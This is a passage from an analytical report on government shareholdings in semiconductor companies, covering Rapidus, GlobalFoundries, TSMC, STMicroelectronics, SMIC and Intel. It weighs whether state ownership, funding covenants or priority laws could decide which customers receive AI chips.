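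Thirty-two companies invested ¥167.6 billion alongside IPA in February 2026, well above the ¥130 billion the government had expected. They include Canon, Fujitsu, Honda, IBM Japan, Kioxia, NTT, SoftBank, Sony, Toyota and several banks (Rapidus, 2026). Eight of the 32 had also invested in 2022. The average contribution in February was about ¥5 billion, while the largest private shareholding probably cost about ¥21 billion in total.

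Many of the investors also do business with Rapidus, or may want to. Fujitsu and IBM Japan are developing AI chips that Rapidus will probably make, according to GMT8 Press' *The Japanese government will provide additional support of over 600 billion yen* (2026). Dai Nippon Printing is developing photomasks, the patterned plates used to print circuits, for Rapidus's production line (DNP, 2026). A customer would like low chip prices and priority in the factory, a supplier would like high prices for its materials, and a bank mainly wants Rapidus to be able to repay loans.

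Together, these investors have more than 80 percent of the votes in normal times, but none has much more than 10 percent. Rapidus's managers may therefore face little pressure from any one owner. Professor Doi of Keio University told Nikkei that joint public and private investment has often produced irresponsible governance, and that it must be clear who is in charge. Formally, private investors lead Rapidus until a crisis and the state leads afterwards, but managers could be failing for a long time before the company comes close to insolvency.

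Indo raised a similar concern on METI's panel, saying that quarterly reports would not give the state enough oversight. Indo wanted the state to appoint outside directors, who would check how the company was run without interfering in daily business. A METI official worried that private investors would then ask for board seats too. The council left the option open, again citing the possible effect on customers and fundraising.

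Indo also asked for a point at which the government would stop and make Rapidus rethink its plans, because a chipmaker's losses can grow quickly. Conversion would usually come too late, since it requires a looming insolvency or another serious failure. The council told the government to check progress before each new round of support and to reconsider its funding in an emergency. But the public cannot easily judge how strict the checks are, because the panel reviewed Rapidus's progress in private in April 2026 to protect business secrets, and METI publishes only short summaries. One of them, *Rapidus株式会社の事業の進捗状況について* (2026), reported that finances were on plan and that talks with about ten potential customers had reached rough price estimates.

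Mori doubted that the government would get its money back. Machines lose most of their book value in about five years, and nobody can promise that Rapidus's shares will be worth more than the state paid. Officials replied that the government would seek to recover the ¥250 billion it had invested in shares, but that research funding was meant to pay off through technology, jobs and taxes. Most of the ¥2.354 trillion may therefore never return to the government directly.

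### What a stock market listing would change

Rapidus hopes to list its shares around fiscal 2031. Members of METI's panel recommended that the state keep its golden share after the listing and tell investors so in advance. Indo cited the energy company INPEX, whose golden share could protect it from a takeover. The panel also advised the government to sell its other shares gradually, because a large sale could depress the share price and suggest that state support was ending.

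A listing could reduce the state's everyday powers even before IPA sold any shares. As the founding companies sold their shares to the public, the largest private shareholding would probably shrink, which would lower IPA's voting limit. If no private investor had more than 4 percent of the votes, IPA could have at most 5 percent. It would also lose its veto over directors, which applies only when a non-state shareholder has at least 5 percent.

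If a bidder then bought 6 percent, IPA's limit would rise to 7 percent and its veto over directors would return in time for the next election. Under these terms, the state would have little say over a widely held company but could resist a takeover. METI could still agree on different terms with Rapidus before the listing, since the council recommended reviewing the share design as market conditions changed.

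METI's conditions provide for conversion of the class shares only in a crisis, so the government and Rapidus would have to agree on how IPA could sell them as ordinary voting shares. The sales would gradually reduce the votes that IPA could gain in a later crisis, but the state could sell every other share and still use its golden share to block a merger or the transfer of core technology.

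## State shares in other chipmakers: GlobalFoundries, TSMC, STMicroelectronics and SMIC

The American holding in Intel and the Japanese one in Rapidus are too new to show how governments behave as long-term shareholders. Four other chipmakers have had state shareholders for much longer. Abu Dhabi owns most of GlobalFoundries, Taiwan's government helped found TSMC, France and Italy jointly own more than a quarter of STMicroelectronics, and several Chinese state bodies own parts of SMIC. Of the four, only TSMC and SMIC make advanced AI chips.

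| Company | State shareholders | Seats on the board | Rights beyond ordinary votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries | Mubadala (Abu Dhabi), 73% in May 2026 | 5 of 13, with a right to name a majority | Vetoes over top managers, new shares and large deals; access to information |
| TSMC | National Development Fund (Taiwan), about 6.4% in 2025 | 1 of 10 | No veto |
| STMicroelectronics | France and Italy jointly, 27.5% in 2025 | Equal numbers of French and Italian nominees on a board of nine | An agreement between the two governments on nominations and voting |
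| SMIC | A state telecoms group, about 14%, and two national chip funds, together about 9%, at the end of 2024 | Non-executive directors from the telecoms group and the funds | Rights to nominate directors |

### GlobalFoundries and its majority owner

Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund wholly owned by the government of Abu Dhabi, held 81.0 percent of GlobalFoundries at the end of 2025, according to the foundry's annual report, *Form 20-F*. It has since sold some of its shares. A sale in May 2026 raised about $1.8 billion, according to *Mubadala Technology Investment Company in Sale of GlobalFoundries Shares* (2026) by Cleary Gottlieb, the law firm that handled it. That sale of 22 million shares left Mubadala with 73 percent, according to EnterpriseAM's *Mubadala capitalizes on US stock rally with USD 1.9 bn GlobalFoundries sale*.

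Each of Mubadala's shares has one vote, like everyone else's. A separate agreement, signed before GlobalFoundries listed on the stock market in 2021, gives the fund a long list of vetoes. GlobalFoundries needs Mubadala's consent to:

- hire or dismiss its chief executive, finance chief or chief legal officer;
- issue new shares, with customary exceptions;
- buy or sell assets worth more than $300 million in one deal, or $500 million in a year, outside its ordinary business;
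- take on more than $200 million of debt, with some exceptions;
- merge, undergo a change of control or wind itself up;
- materially change the nature of its business, or change the size of its board.

Mubadala keeps these vetoes until it owns less than 30 percent of the company. It can nominate most of the directors as long as it still has at least half of the shares it held when GlobalFoundries listed. It presumably held at least 469 million then, because it owned 450 million at the end of 2025 and had sold 18.7 million in May 2024. Half of that is about 235 million shares, or 42 percent of the company, so Mubadala could give up its majority of the votes and still nominate most of the board.

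Mubadala has so far designated only five of GlobalFoundries' thirteen directors. It can designate more, and as long as it owns over half of the shares, it can also vote out any of the other eight. It is also entitled to information about the company, which it may pass to its advisers and lenders. The US Commerce Department has no comparable standing right at Intel.

Mubadala has put one of its own people in charge of GlobalFoundries. In November 2023 it lent Tim Breen to the company as chief operating officer, and GlobalFoundries reimbursed a Mubadala affiliate for his pay. Breen became a GlobalFoundries employee in January 2025 and chief executive that April. Mubadala could have vetoed his appointment as chief executive, so it must at least have agreed to it. Private investment firms often place their own people in companies they own, so the appointment is good evidence of an owner's influence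 but little evidence either way on whether Abu Dhabi has political aims for the company.

GlobalFoundries' decision in August 2018 to stop developing its 7-nanometre process mattered more to the supply of AI chips. The process would have kept the company in competition with TSMC. Its largest customer, AMD, took its newest designs to TSMC. Mubadala, then the sole owner of GlobalFoundries, could have preserved another supplier of leading-edge chips by paying for the process, but did not. Managers said the process would cost too much for the business they could expect, and a private owner would probably have accepted that explanation too.

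Abu Dhabi now wants large numbers of AI processors for its own data centres. Its majority stake in GlobalFoundries gives it no direct way to get them, because the company left the part of the chip industry that makes them.

### A second government in the same company

The United States is increasing its small stake in GlobalFoundries. On October 14, 2026, the company announced that it would operate two new fabs at its site in Malta, New York, with up to $21 billion from Japan. Under a separate agreement mentioned in the announcement, the Commerce Department will receive about 4 percent of GlobalFoundries (reproduced in Design & Reuse, *GlobalFoundries selected to operate two new semiconductor fabs in New York*). Breen said that the government's holding would rise from 3 percent to 7 percent (Dina, 2026, *GlobalFoundries to run two Japan-funded fabs as US stake rises to 7%*).

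The first 3 percent is a little hard to reconcile with the two awards Commerce had announced to GlobalFoundries in return for shares, of up to $375 million and $300 million. At about $86 a share, the price Mubadala got in May 2026, $675 million would buy 1.4 percent of the company. At the price Mubadala got for other shares in March, less than half as much, the same sum would have bought nearly 3 percent. Breen's figure makes sense if Commerce's shares were priced well below the May market, but neither side has published the calculation.

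They have not announced a price for the other 4 percent either. That stake is about 22 million shares, the same number that Mubadala sold in May for roughly $1.8 billion. Commerce also agreed in October to redirect up to $955 million of an existing CHIPS Act award to other GlobalFoundries projects without increasing the total, according to Semiconductor Today's *GlobalFoundries’ CHIPS Program award amended to support $5bn investment*. GlobalFoundries gained more convenient grant terms and a role in the Japanese-funded project, which will pay it fees for at least 20 years. It appears to have given shares in exchange for these, though the announcement does not link them. Associated Press' *GlobalFoundries to open 2 new chip plants in New York* (2026) cites a post in which Trump likened the shares to the government's Intel stake.

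If the 4 percent consists of new shares, the deal probably required Mubadala's consent. In that case, one government's fund could have vetoed another government's investment. Even once it holds 7 percent, Commerce will be unable to win or block an ordinary vote against Mubadala.

The new fabs may give Washington more control than the shares do. The US government and Japanese interests will jointly own the factories and GlobalFoundries will run them, according to a Reuters report that Dina cites. A factory's owner can use the operating contract to set which customers get priority and what the operator must report, but nobody has published such terms for these fabs. They will make chips for cars, industrial systems and communications networks, so they would not help much with control of AI computing power. The first should open in 2029, and the partners will decide on the second by the end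 of 2028, depending on demand.

### What "non-controlling" means in Commerce's other deals

Commerce has also used CHIPS Act money to seek shares in much smaller companies. In December 2025 it moved to take a $150 million stake in xLight, a startup developing laser technology for chipmaking (Nazzaro, 2026, *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies*). In May 2026 it announced about $2 billion for nine companies working on quantum computing, including the $375 million for GlobalFoundries. *GlobalFoundries Wins $375M CHIPS Act Quantum Award for Minority Equity Stake* reports that the company had to give the government a small stake in return.

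The Department of Commerce followed on July 29, 2026 with letters of intent to seven companies, worth up to $874 million in all.

| Company | Maximum award | Research to be funded |
|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries | $300 million | Optical connections placed beside AI processors |
| Kepler | $245 million | A new type of AI memory |
| Multibeam | $140 million | Packaging that stacks and connects chips |
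| Extropic | $75 million | Low-energy computing based on natural thermal fluctuations |
| Thintronics | $50 million | Insulating layers for connections between chips |
| OBSIDIA Semiconductors | $34 million | Detecting counterfeit or malicious components |
| Aeluma | $30 million | Materials for optical connections |

As a condition of the money, Commerce will take "a minority, non-controlling equity stake in each company". The announcement gives no percentages or share prices and does not define "non-controlling". The term ordinarily means that Commerce will not have most of the votes or the power to choose most of the board. Commerce could still pledge to vote with management, as at Intel, or it could be free to vote as it chooses, and it could have a board seat, regular access to information or vetoes like those at US Steel.

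The missing terms matter more at a startup than at GlobalFoundries. A $150 million stake could make the government the largest shareholder in a company like xLight, and startup investors commonly negotiate vetoes over new shares or a sale of the business. Such rights could be somewhat relevant to AI hardware. OBSIDIA, for instance, researches ways to trace where components come from, and a government with a veto over a sale could keep that technology from a foreign buyer. It could also do so through its existing reviews of foreign investment, or by attaching a covenant to the grant.

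A letter of intent is preliminary, and Commerce must carry out further checks and approve each final award. By early December 2026, it appeared to have announced no final award for any of the seven July deals. The final GlobalFoundries award that the Department of Commerce (2026) announced on September 8 was the $375 million for quantum research. It is also unclear from the public record whether the xLight deal has closed.

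GlobalFoundries will receive the quantum funding over five years as it reaches milestones, according to Evertiq's *GlobalFoundries finalises $375 million CHIPS award* (2026). Commerce dropped its milestones at Intel when it took shares there, but at GlobalFoundries it is asking for shares while keeping its power to withhold payment. If the research falls behind, stopping the payments will surely have more effect than voting a few percent of the stock against Mubadala.

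The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, found that when the Commerce Department set the size of new awards, it considered whether a company would provide equity. A company that wants a large grant therefore has a reason to offer shares before anyone threatens it. GAO's *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026) counts nine projects funded since July 2025 and amendments to the existing awards of 14 companies. Senator Todd Young, a Republican who drafted the foundation of the CHIPS Act, had objected to the Intel deal, saying Congress never intended the law to be used to take major stakes in companies. If a court agreed with him, these smaller deals would also be in doubt.

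### TSMC

Taiwan's government provided nearly half of TSMC's capital when the company began in 1987. The Dutch electronics company Philips put in a little over a quarter, and Taiwanese businesses supplied the rest. Several of those businesses were reluctant, and TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, has described senior officials pressing them to invest. A company that only made chips designed by others had no proven market, so it is hard to see who else would have funded it. The state's money was decisive, and this was probably the most consequential use of state shareholding in the industry's history.

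The government later sold most of its TSMC shares. Its National Development Fund still held about 6.4 percent in 2025, and a senior official represents the fund on the ten-member board. The fund has no golden share, and its shares carry the same votes as other investors' shares.

Taiwan's government cares a great deal about where TSMC builds its most advanced factories, partly because it believes other countries will help defend an island that makes chips they need. At the White House with Trump in March 2025, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, announced another $100 billion of investment in the United States. If the fund's board seat gave Taiwan strong control over the company, this would have been an obvious time to use it. There is no public sign that the fund's director opposed the plan, and President Lai Ching-te endorsed it when he appeared with Wei a few days later. In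 July 2026 TSMC announced plans to spend a further $100 billion in the United States, according to the Associated Press.

Officials said they would protect Taiwan's position through the law, which requires Taiwanese companies to get government approval for large investments abroad. Ministers have long insisted that TSMC's foreign fabs use technology at least a generation behind its best. The government could enforce that policy without owning any TSMC shares. Its board seat probably gives ministers earlier and better information about the company's plans, which is useful to a regulator, but they could also require TSMC to report its plans when it applies for approval.

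### STMicroelectronics

STMicroelectronics (ST) makes chips for cars, phones and industrial machines. It was formed in 1987 by the merger of an Italian and a French state-owned chipmaker, and the two governments have shared power in it since. Italy's economy ministry and Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, each own half of a Dutch holding company that owns 27.5 percent of ST. The two shareholders nominate equal numbers of members to ST's supervisory board, which oversees the managers, and must normally agree on how the holding company votes.

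In 2025 France and Italy disagreed about STMicroelectronics' chief executive, Jean-Marc Chery, who is French. Italy wanted him replaced. ST's sales had fallen by more than a fifth the year before, and it was planning thousands of job cuts, some of them in Italy. American investors had also sued the company, alleging that its managers had misled them about its prospects.

That spring the Italian government proposed Marcello Sala, a senior official at the economy ministry, for a seat on the supervisory board, but the board refused to nominate him. Giancarlo Giorgetti, Italy's economy minister, called the refusal unacceptable and publicly withdrew his support for Chery. The board declared its confidence in Chery, who stayed on. Another Italian candidate, Simonetta Acri, joined the board in May.

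Part of Italy's difficulty was that it could not vote its considerable stake in ST alone. Italy holds that indirect 13.75 percent stake through a holding company it owns equally with France, so France could stop it from using the votes against Chery just by disagreeing. Without French support, Italy needed the support of the supervisory board's independent members, who owe their duties to ST as a whole.

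The arrangement makes it easier for the French and Italian governments to block changes at ST than to make them. A bidder would struggle to take over the company if both governments objected, and neither government can easily move its research or factories to its own country. A government that buys chip shares together with an ally, as the United States and Japan plan to do with the fabs in Malta, can expect the same difficulty making changes when their interests diverge.

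### SMIC and China's chip funds

SMIC is China's largest foundry and makes processors for Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips. SMIC says it has no controlling shareholder. At the end of 2024 its largest owner was China Information and Communication Technology Group, a state-owned telecoms company, with about 14 percent. The group holds the shares through its subsidiary Datang, which first invested in 2008 and obtained the right to nominate two directors.

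SMIC's next largest state shareholder was the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, with nearly 8 percent. China's finance ministry, state banks and other state-owned companies set it up in 2014 with about ¥139 billion to buy shares in chip companies. A second fund of about ¥204 billion, which held another 1.6 percent of SMIC, followed in 2019, and a third of ¥344 billion, or about $47 billion, in 2024. These shareholdings predate a plan announced in 2025 that would raise the state's holding in SMIC. Under the plan, SMIC would issue new shares to state investors in exchange for their 49 percent of a subsidiary in Beijing.

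The state's ownership is more concentrated in the factory that matters most for AI. SMIC put its most advanced production into a Shanghai subsidiary, known as SMIC South. In May 2020 the second Big Fund and a Shanghai city fund agreed to invest $2.25 billion in it. Afterwards the ownership was as follows:

| Shareholder in SMIC South, after the 2020 investment | Percentage |
|---|---|
| SMIC | 38.5 |
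| Second Big Fund | 23.1 |
| First Big Fund | 14.6 |
| First Shanghai fund | 12.3 |
| Second Shanghai fund | 11.5 |

National and city funds therefore owned 61.5 percent of the subsidiary, although SMIC still ran it and included it in its accounts. Most of the state's investment in advanced chips did not appear in SMIC's own list of shareholders.

In June 2011, when Datang owned nearly a fifth of SMIC, chief executive David Wang failed to win re-election to the board at the annual meeting, and press reports attributed the defeat to Datang's votes. Wang resigned soon afterwards. Datang had reportedly favoured SMIC's chief operating officer as his successor, but the board chose Chiu Tzu-yin. Datang could defeat a director with a minority stake because many other shareholders did not vote, but it could not fill the vacancy on its own. It is also uncertain whether Datang was acting for the government,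 since it was an SMIC customer and had been arguing with the managers about its own commercial interests.

SMIC also has a Communist Party committee, and Chinese news reports describe the company's chairman, Liu Xunfeng, as the committee's secretary. Chinese law requires companies to let the Party organise inside them, whether or not the state owns shares. In companies that the state fully owns, such committees discuss major decisions before the board does. SMIC does not publish what its committee discusses, so outsiders can't tell whether it decides matters such as which customers get capacity, or mostly handles personnel and political education.

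There are at least three explanations for SMIC's work on Huawei's AI chips, and more than one may be true. The simplest is that SMIC could expect a large customer that would pay high prices and had no alternative. American export rules cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, and SMIC was the only Chinese foundry able to make anything close to what Huawei needed. Huawei allegedly obtained TSMC chips through front companies, which suggests that it preferred TSMC when it could get it.

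Government pressure explains some of the demand for SMIC's chips. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged the country's technology companies from buying Nvidia's chips, which left more orders for Huawei and other domestic designers, and so for SMIC, their foundry. The policy would have had the same effect if the state had owned none of SMIC.

State ownership explains SMIC's capacity better than it explains its choice of customer. Export controls keep the newest lithography machines out of China, so SMIC has had to make 7-nanometre chips by a slower and more expensive method, and outside estimates have put its yields far below TSMC's. A private investor might well have refused to finance a plant on those terms, but the Big Funds accepted them because they wanted China to have one. They might have achieved the same with grants or cheap loans, as Japan has mostly done with Rapidus, so buying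 shares was one way to deliver the money and perhaps recover some of it.

There is not enough evidence to distinguish between these explanations. A case where SMIC turned down a more profitable order so that it could make AI chips for Huawei would help, as would knowing whether a shareholder, the Party committee or a ministry gave the instruction. Without such a case, it is safer to conclude that the state paid for much of SMIC's advanced capacity and shaped the market for its chips than that state shareholders chose who received them.

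### Which decisions ownership changed

The clearest case of a state shareholder influencing who ran a chipmaker is Wang's removal at SMIC in 2011, because votes decided it and Datang had enough of them. State ownership probably also influenced Breen's rise at GlobalFoundries, since a foundry with different owners would have been unlikely to recruit its chief executive from Mubadala.

State shareholders also decided whether some factories were built. TSMC in 1987 and SMIC's Shanghai plant in 2020 both depended on public investors who would accept risks that private investors disliked. In both cases the state's capital mattered much more than its voting rights, and a government could have supplied that capital in another form. GlobalFoundries, by contrast, withdrew from advanced chips in 2018 when the state that fully controlled it declined to fund them, for reasons that would have persuaded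 most private owners.

Elsewhere the shares had little to do with the outcome. Taiwan relies on its investment law to limit what TSMC builds abroad, and Italy did not get a new chief executive at ST despite its shareholding. Commerce obtained its stake in GlobalFoundries while it controlled grants and access to a Japanese-funded project, so the shares were a result of its influence. No state shareholder in these episodes can be shown to have used its votes or vetoes to choose a customer, add a function to a chip or make a company follow export law.

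## Could ownership decide who gets the chips?

A government could affect who gets a foundry's chips by persuading chip designers to become customers, or by telling the foundry which customers to serve first. American officials have worked hard to find customers for Intel. There is no public evidence that they have tried to tell Intel which existing customers to serve first, and Commerce's shares give them no right to do so.

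### The search for customers

In May 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Commerce Secretary Lutnick had met repeatedly over the previous year with Tim Cook of Apple, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX. Lutnick was trying to persuade them to do business with Intel, according to a wire story in The Spokesman-Review. Quartz (2026) reports that Trump also pitched Intel to Cook.

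Intel has since made or discussed deals with all of these companies, and with others not mentioned in accounts of Lutnick's meetings. In the table, 18A is Intel's newest process in production, 18A-P is an improved version, and 14A is the next generation.

| Company | What the deal covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Investment in Intel and joint design of processors | Nvidia owns the shares; it was reportedly still evaluating 14A in September |
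| Tesla and SpaceX | Use of 14A at Terafab, a planned chip plant in Texas | Behind schedule; Tesla is discussing Intel's own fabs as a backup |
| Apple | Some chips for Macs and iPhones | Trump announced it in June; neither company has confirmed it |
| Socionext (Japan) | Development of new chips on 18A-P | Announced in August |
| Microsoft | Packaging for its own chips, and supply of Intel server processors | Long-term agreement announced in November |
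| Unnamed customer | Manufacturing on 18A-P | Signed by November 18; volume undisclosed |

The Nvidia deal has brought Intel money and design work, but no announced order to make Nvidia's AI processors. When the companies announced the deal in September 2025, Huang told reporters that the Trump administration had not been involved. The Journal later reported that Nvidia and SpaceX had both signed with Intel under pressure from the administration, according to MacRumors' *Apple Agreed to Intel Chips Amid White House Tariff Talks* (2026). Lutnick may well have pressed Huang on Intel's behalf while Nvidia worked out this deal on its own.

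*Winning Tesla With 14A Is A Big Boost For Intel’s Foundry Business* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, confirmed the Terafab partnership on an earnings call in spring 2026. *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít* (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026) describes a plan in which Terafab licenses Intel's process and Musk's team builds and runs the plant. Intel would therefore have little say over who gets Terafab's chips, and a shareholder in Intel would have even less.

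Musk expects the first test chip in May or June 2027 and volume production in the third quarter of 2028, a timetable he calls "very aggressive". Delivery of an important machine has already slipped into 2027. Prior (2026), citing The Information, reports in *Terafab Delays Prompt Tesla (NASDAQ* that Tesla has responded by discussing whether Intel's existing foundry could make Tesla's AI chips. A deal would bring Intel's own fabs a large AI customer, but so far the companies are only talking.

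The details of the Apple deal are less clear. Trump announced it in a late-night post in June 2026. The post surprised Intel's executives, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *Intel, Apple were in talks for months about chip deal* (Goswami, 2026). The two companies had been negotiating for months, but Goswami could not learn how far they had got. Intel declined to comment. In July, a person familiar with the negotiations told the Journal that Apple planned to use Intel for some Mac and iPhone chips, while TSMC would still make most of Apple's designs.

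On November 18 Tan said that Intel had "just signed the first customer" for 18A. Intel's technology chief later specified that the process was 18A-P. *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* (Stan, 2026) points out that Socionext had chosen the same process in August, and Intel has not explained the discrepancy. In 2024, before the government owned any shares, Microsoft and Amazon had also each announced plans for a chip on 18A. An announced customer may still be far from ordering wafers in volume.

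*인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보…파운드리 재건 신호탄?* (박, 2026) reports that Microsoft's new agreement with Intel covers advanced packaging and is separate from the 18A-P contract with an unnamed customer. According to OnMSFT, Tan has said that Intel will not name foundry customers unless they want the publicity. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials helped Intel win the 18A-P customer.

### Tariffs, scarce capacity or better chips

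Apple had a strong reason to listen to Lutnick because in August 2025 the administration was proposing a 100 percent tariff on imported semiconductors. Cook went to Washington to argue against it. Trump and Lutnick used the meetings to urge him to have Intel make some of Apple's chips, according to the Journal's July report. Apple obtained an exemption after pledging to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in the United States, much of which it had already planned to spend. Hess (2026), in *Trump admin reportedly urged Apple to procure chips from Intel*, says Apple may have avoided the tariff partly by agreeing to work with Intel.

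Cook announced the pledge beside Trump on August 6, 2025, the day before Trump demanded Tan's resignation and 16 days before the government agreed to take shares in Intel. If Trump and Lutnick made their request around that time, they were promoting Intel before the government had any investment in it. Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, had similarly met investors in Nvidia and Apple and encouraged them to push both companies towards American foundries, CNBC reported, though she had no tariff of that size to bargain with.

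Apple also needed more manufacturing capacity. Cook told investors in spring 2026 that supply constraints at Apple's contract manufacturer had held back iPhone sales. Ben Bajarin, an analyst at Creative Strategies quoted by the Chinese news site ifeng, said that Amazon, Microsoft and Google were also struggling to get enough capacity from TSMC for their processors. A company short of capacity would probably consider Intel whatever Washington wanted.

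Intel has meanwhile become a more credible supplier. Yields on its 18A process were improving by 7 to 8 percent a month by May 2026, according to TrendForce's *Intel 18A Yields Up 7%–8% Monthly as 2H26 Customers Expected* (2026). In June Intel moved 18A-P into "risk production", in which a chipmaker makes small batches to prove that a process works. Hsiao (2026), in *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*, reports lower costs in October but says work on outside customers' programmes remained unfinished.

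The order of events suggests that the administration's pressure alone was not enough. Apple heard the request in August 2025, but reports of a deal appeared only the following May, after Intel's yields had improved and TSMC's capacity had tightened. Socionext and Microsoft signed without any reported push from Lutnick. But the pressure may explain why Apple started talking to Intel so early, and why it chose Intel over Samsung, another possible second supplier.

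The Journal credits the government's stake with making Apple willing to engage with Intel, which is commercially plausible. In July 2025 Intel had warned investors that it might abandon its 14A process unless it found a significant outside customer. A chip designer needs several years to move a product line to a new foundry and would hesitate to start if Intel might drop the process. Once the government had put almost $9 billion into Intel and boasted about it, customers could assume that Washington would try hard to keep the foundry open. A large grant or loan might have reassured them too.

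Buying from Intel could also please the administration. Fortune (2025) quotes the technology consultant Carolina Milanesi, who thought a partnership would earn Apple "brownie points". None of this depends on a right attached to the shares. Lutnick did not need Commerce's votes to meet Cook, and the government's power to threaten Apple came from tariffs.

### Who could put one customer ahead of another

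Deciding the order in which a foundry serves its customers is a different kind of power. Foundries normally set that order through contracts. Customers may reserve capacity years ahead, and some offer to pay Intel in advance for it, according to a post on SemiWiki. The table compares ways a government might change the order.

| Route | Intel | Rapidus |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholder vote | Commerce votes with the board, with narrow exceptions | IPA has 11.5 percent of the votes, and a majority only after a crisis conversion |
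| Board seat | None | No right to a seat in the published conditions |
| Veto | None | A golden share, but no general veto over customers |
| Funding covenant | Limits on certain foreign dealings; no published ranking of customers | Progress checks before new funding; no published ranking of customers |
| Reserved defence work | Secure Enclave | None announced |
| Priority orders by law | Defense Production Act | Emergency laws that fit chips poorly |

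A shareholder vote is a poor way to decide who gets the chips, even for an owner with many more votes than Commerce, because shareholders do not set production schedules. Rapidus's shareholders could in principle write a rule about customers into its charter, but the Japanese government would not currently have the two-thirds of the votes needed, even if it converted its class shares.

Conversion is also most likely when the state would have little use for it in allocating chips, because a foundry heading for insolvency probably has too few orders to need to ration them. The other grounds for conversion, such as false accounts, could still arise at a busy foundry.

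A board seat would let a government's nominee see the capacity plans and argue for a customer, but not decide alone who gets the chips. A veto could block a customer but could not give a favoured one priority.

A *funding covenant* can be much more specific. The European Union's Chips Act of 2023 gives approved factories privileges such as faster permits. In return, the European Commission can require them to put orders for critical sectors first during a declared chip crisis. It can require the same of companies that accept this condition in exchange for public money. The US and Japanese governments could have asked for something similar when they funded Intel and Rapidus. Japan still can, because Rapidus needs more money and METI reviews its progress before providing it.

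Secure Enclave, the defence chip programme, is the closest thing the government has to reserved capacity at Intel. The government negotiated it in 2024 as a customer and funder, before owning any Intel shares. The detailed terms are not public, so it is unclear how many wafers Intel must set aside or what happens to capacity the military does not use.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the US government its most direct power over which customers a company supplies first. The government can attach a priority rating to an order that supports national defence. A company must generally accept a rated order if it can fill it, and must delay unrated orders when they conflict with it. The law also protects the company from damages claims by customers whose orders it delays as a result. Congress must renew the law's main powers periodically.

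The Bureau of Industry and Security runs the priority system for industrial goods and can use it at TSMC's fabs in Arizona or Samsung's in Texas just as it can at Intel's. Owning shares doesn't change this legal power, though an agency that owned shares in one of the three companies might be tempted to use it unevenly.

Even the threat of legal compulsion can help a government get information from chipmakers. During the 2021 chip shortage, the US Commerce Department asked semiconductor companies for data on their inventories and orders, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that she might compel them if they refused. TSMC, Samsung and others responded, although the US government owned no shares in them.

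Japan has no law as convenient for chips. A law passed after the 1973 oil crisis lets ministers intervene in the sale of essential goods during a shortage, and the government used it in 2020 to buy face masks for Hokkaido. Applying it to 2-nanometre wafers from a factory there would require a much broader reading of the law.

### An example with 10,000 wafers

Suppose an American foundry can make 10,000 wafers a month and receives orders for 15,000. A cloud company wants 10,500, a defence supplier wants 1,500 and a foreign AI laboratory wants 3,000. The foundry has made no firm promises, so it gives each customer two-thirds of its order. The next table shows how the allocation changes if some capacity is reserved and the foundry divides the rest in proportion to the unfilled orders.

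| Route | Cloud company | Defence supplier | Foreign AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 7,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Small shareholding or one board seat | 7,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Veto over the sale to the laboratory | 8,750 | 1,250 | 0 |
| Covenant to fill defence orders first | 6,611 | 1,500 | 1,889 |
| 1,000 wafers reserved under a defence programme | 6,750 | 1,321 | 1,929 |
| Priority rating for the defence order | 6,611 | 1,500 | 1,889 |
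| Priority rating for the defence order and 2,000 of the cloud company's wafers | 6,804 | 1,500 | 1,696 |

A director nominated by the government might persuade the board to favour the defence supplier, but the shareholding would not require the board to do so. Even a government with enough votes to bring in new managers would have to wait for results, because advanced wafers spend roughly three months in a fab and those already in production would be for existing customers.

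The veto stops the laboratory from getting any wafers but does not guarantee the defence supplier its full order. If the cloud company outbid the defence supplier for the 2,000 wafers freed by the veto, the foundry could sell them all to the cloud company and leave the defence supplier with 1,000. If the laboratory were abroad, an export rule could block the same sale, but it would not determine who got the spare wafers either.

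Under the covenant, the defence order is filled as long as the foundry keeps its promise. If the penalty is repayment of part of a grant, a cloud company might pay the foundry enough to make breaking the promise worthwhile. A priority rating leads to the same allocation of chips, but the foundry's duty comes from a statute with criminal penalties for wilful violations.

The defence programme helps only with the 1,000 wafers it has reserved, and only if the supplier's chips qualify. The other 500 wafers in the defence order have to compete with other customers' orders. The government could fix this by reserving more capacity, but it would have to pay for it.

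In the last row, the government also rates the part of the cloud company's order that supports military computing. A company cannot use a military contract to get priority for its other work, so the rating covers 2,000 wafers and the laboratory still gets almost 1,700. The government would need a much broader allocation order to shut out the laboratory by ranking domestic customers first. The Act allows controls on the general civilian market only after findings that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet defence needs without serious disruption.

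For AI policy, the division of wafers between the cloud company and the laboratory probably matters most, because the defence order is small. Unless a government fully controls the chipmaker, none of the ownership routes lets it move wafers from one to the other as it likes. A government that wanted to help a small domestic AI company would do better to reserve capacity itself and pass it on, as any customer with enough money could try to do.

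Intel would also want its factories' output for its own products. In July 2026, Tan said that demand for those products was outpacing Intel's growing supply (Kovar, *Intel CEO*, 2026). By October, making more Xeon server processors was an "immediate priority", in the words of Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026). The foundry's third-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion included work for Intel's other divisions, which remain its main customers. An official who wanted more Intel wafers for an outside AI company might therefore have to ask Intel to make fewer of its own processors, which could reduce the profits that support the value of the government's shares.

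### Whether a state owner will favour its own company

Commerce could favour Intel without changing its production schedule. The department advises on chip tariffs, grants subsidies and issues export licences, and its decisions affect nearly every large chip designer and foundry. TSMC and Samsung compete with Intel for foundry customers, and the US government has announced no shareholding in either. Semafor reported in 2025 that AMD, which competes with Intel in processors, had held preliminary talks about becoming an Intel foundry customer. An AMD executive choosing between Intel and TSMC has to consider that the department that licenses AMD's exports also profits if Intel does well.

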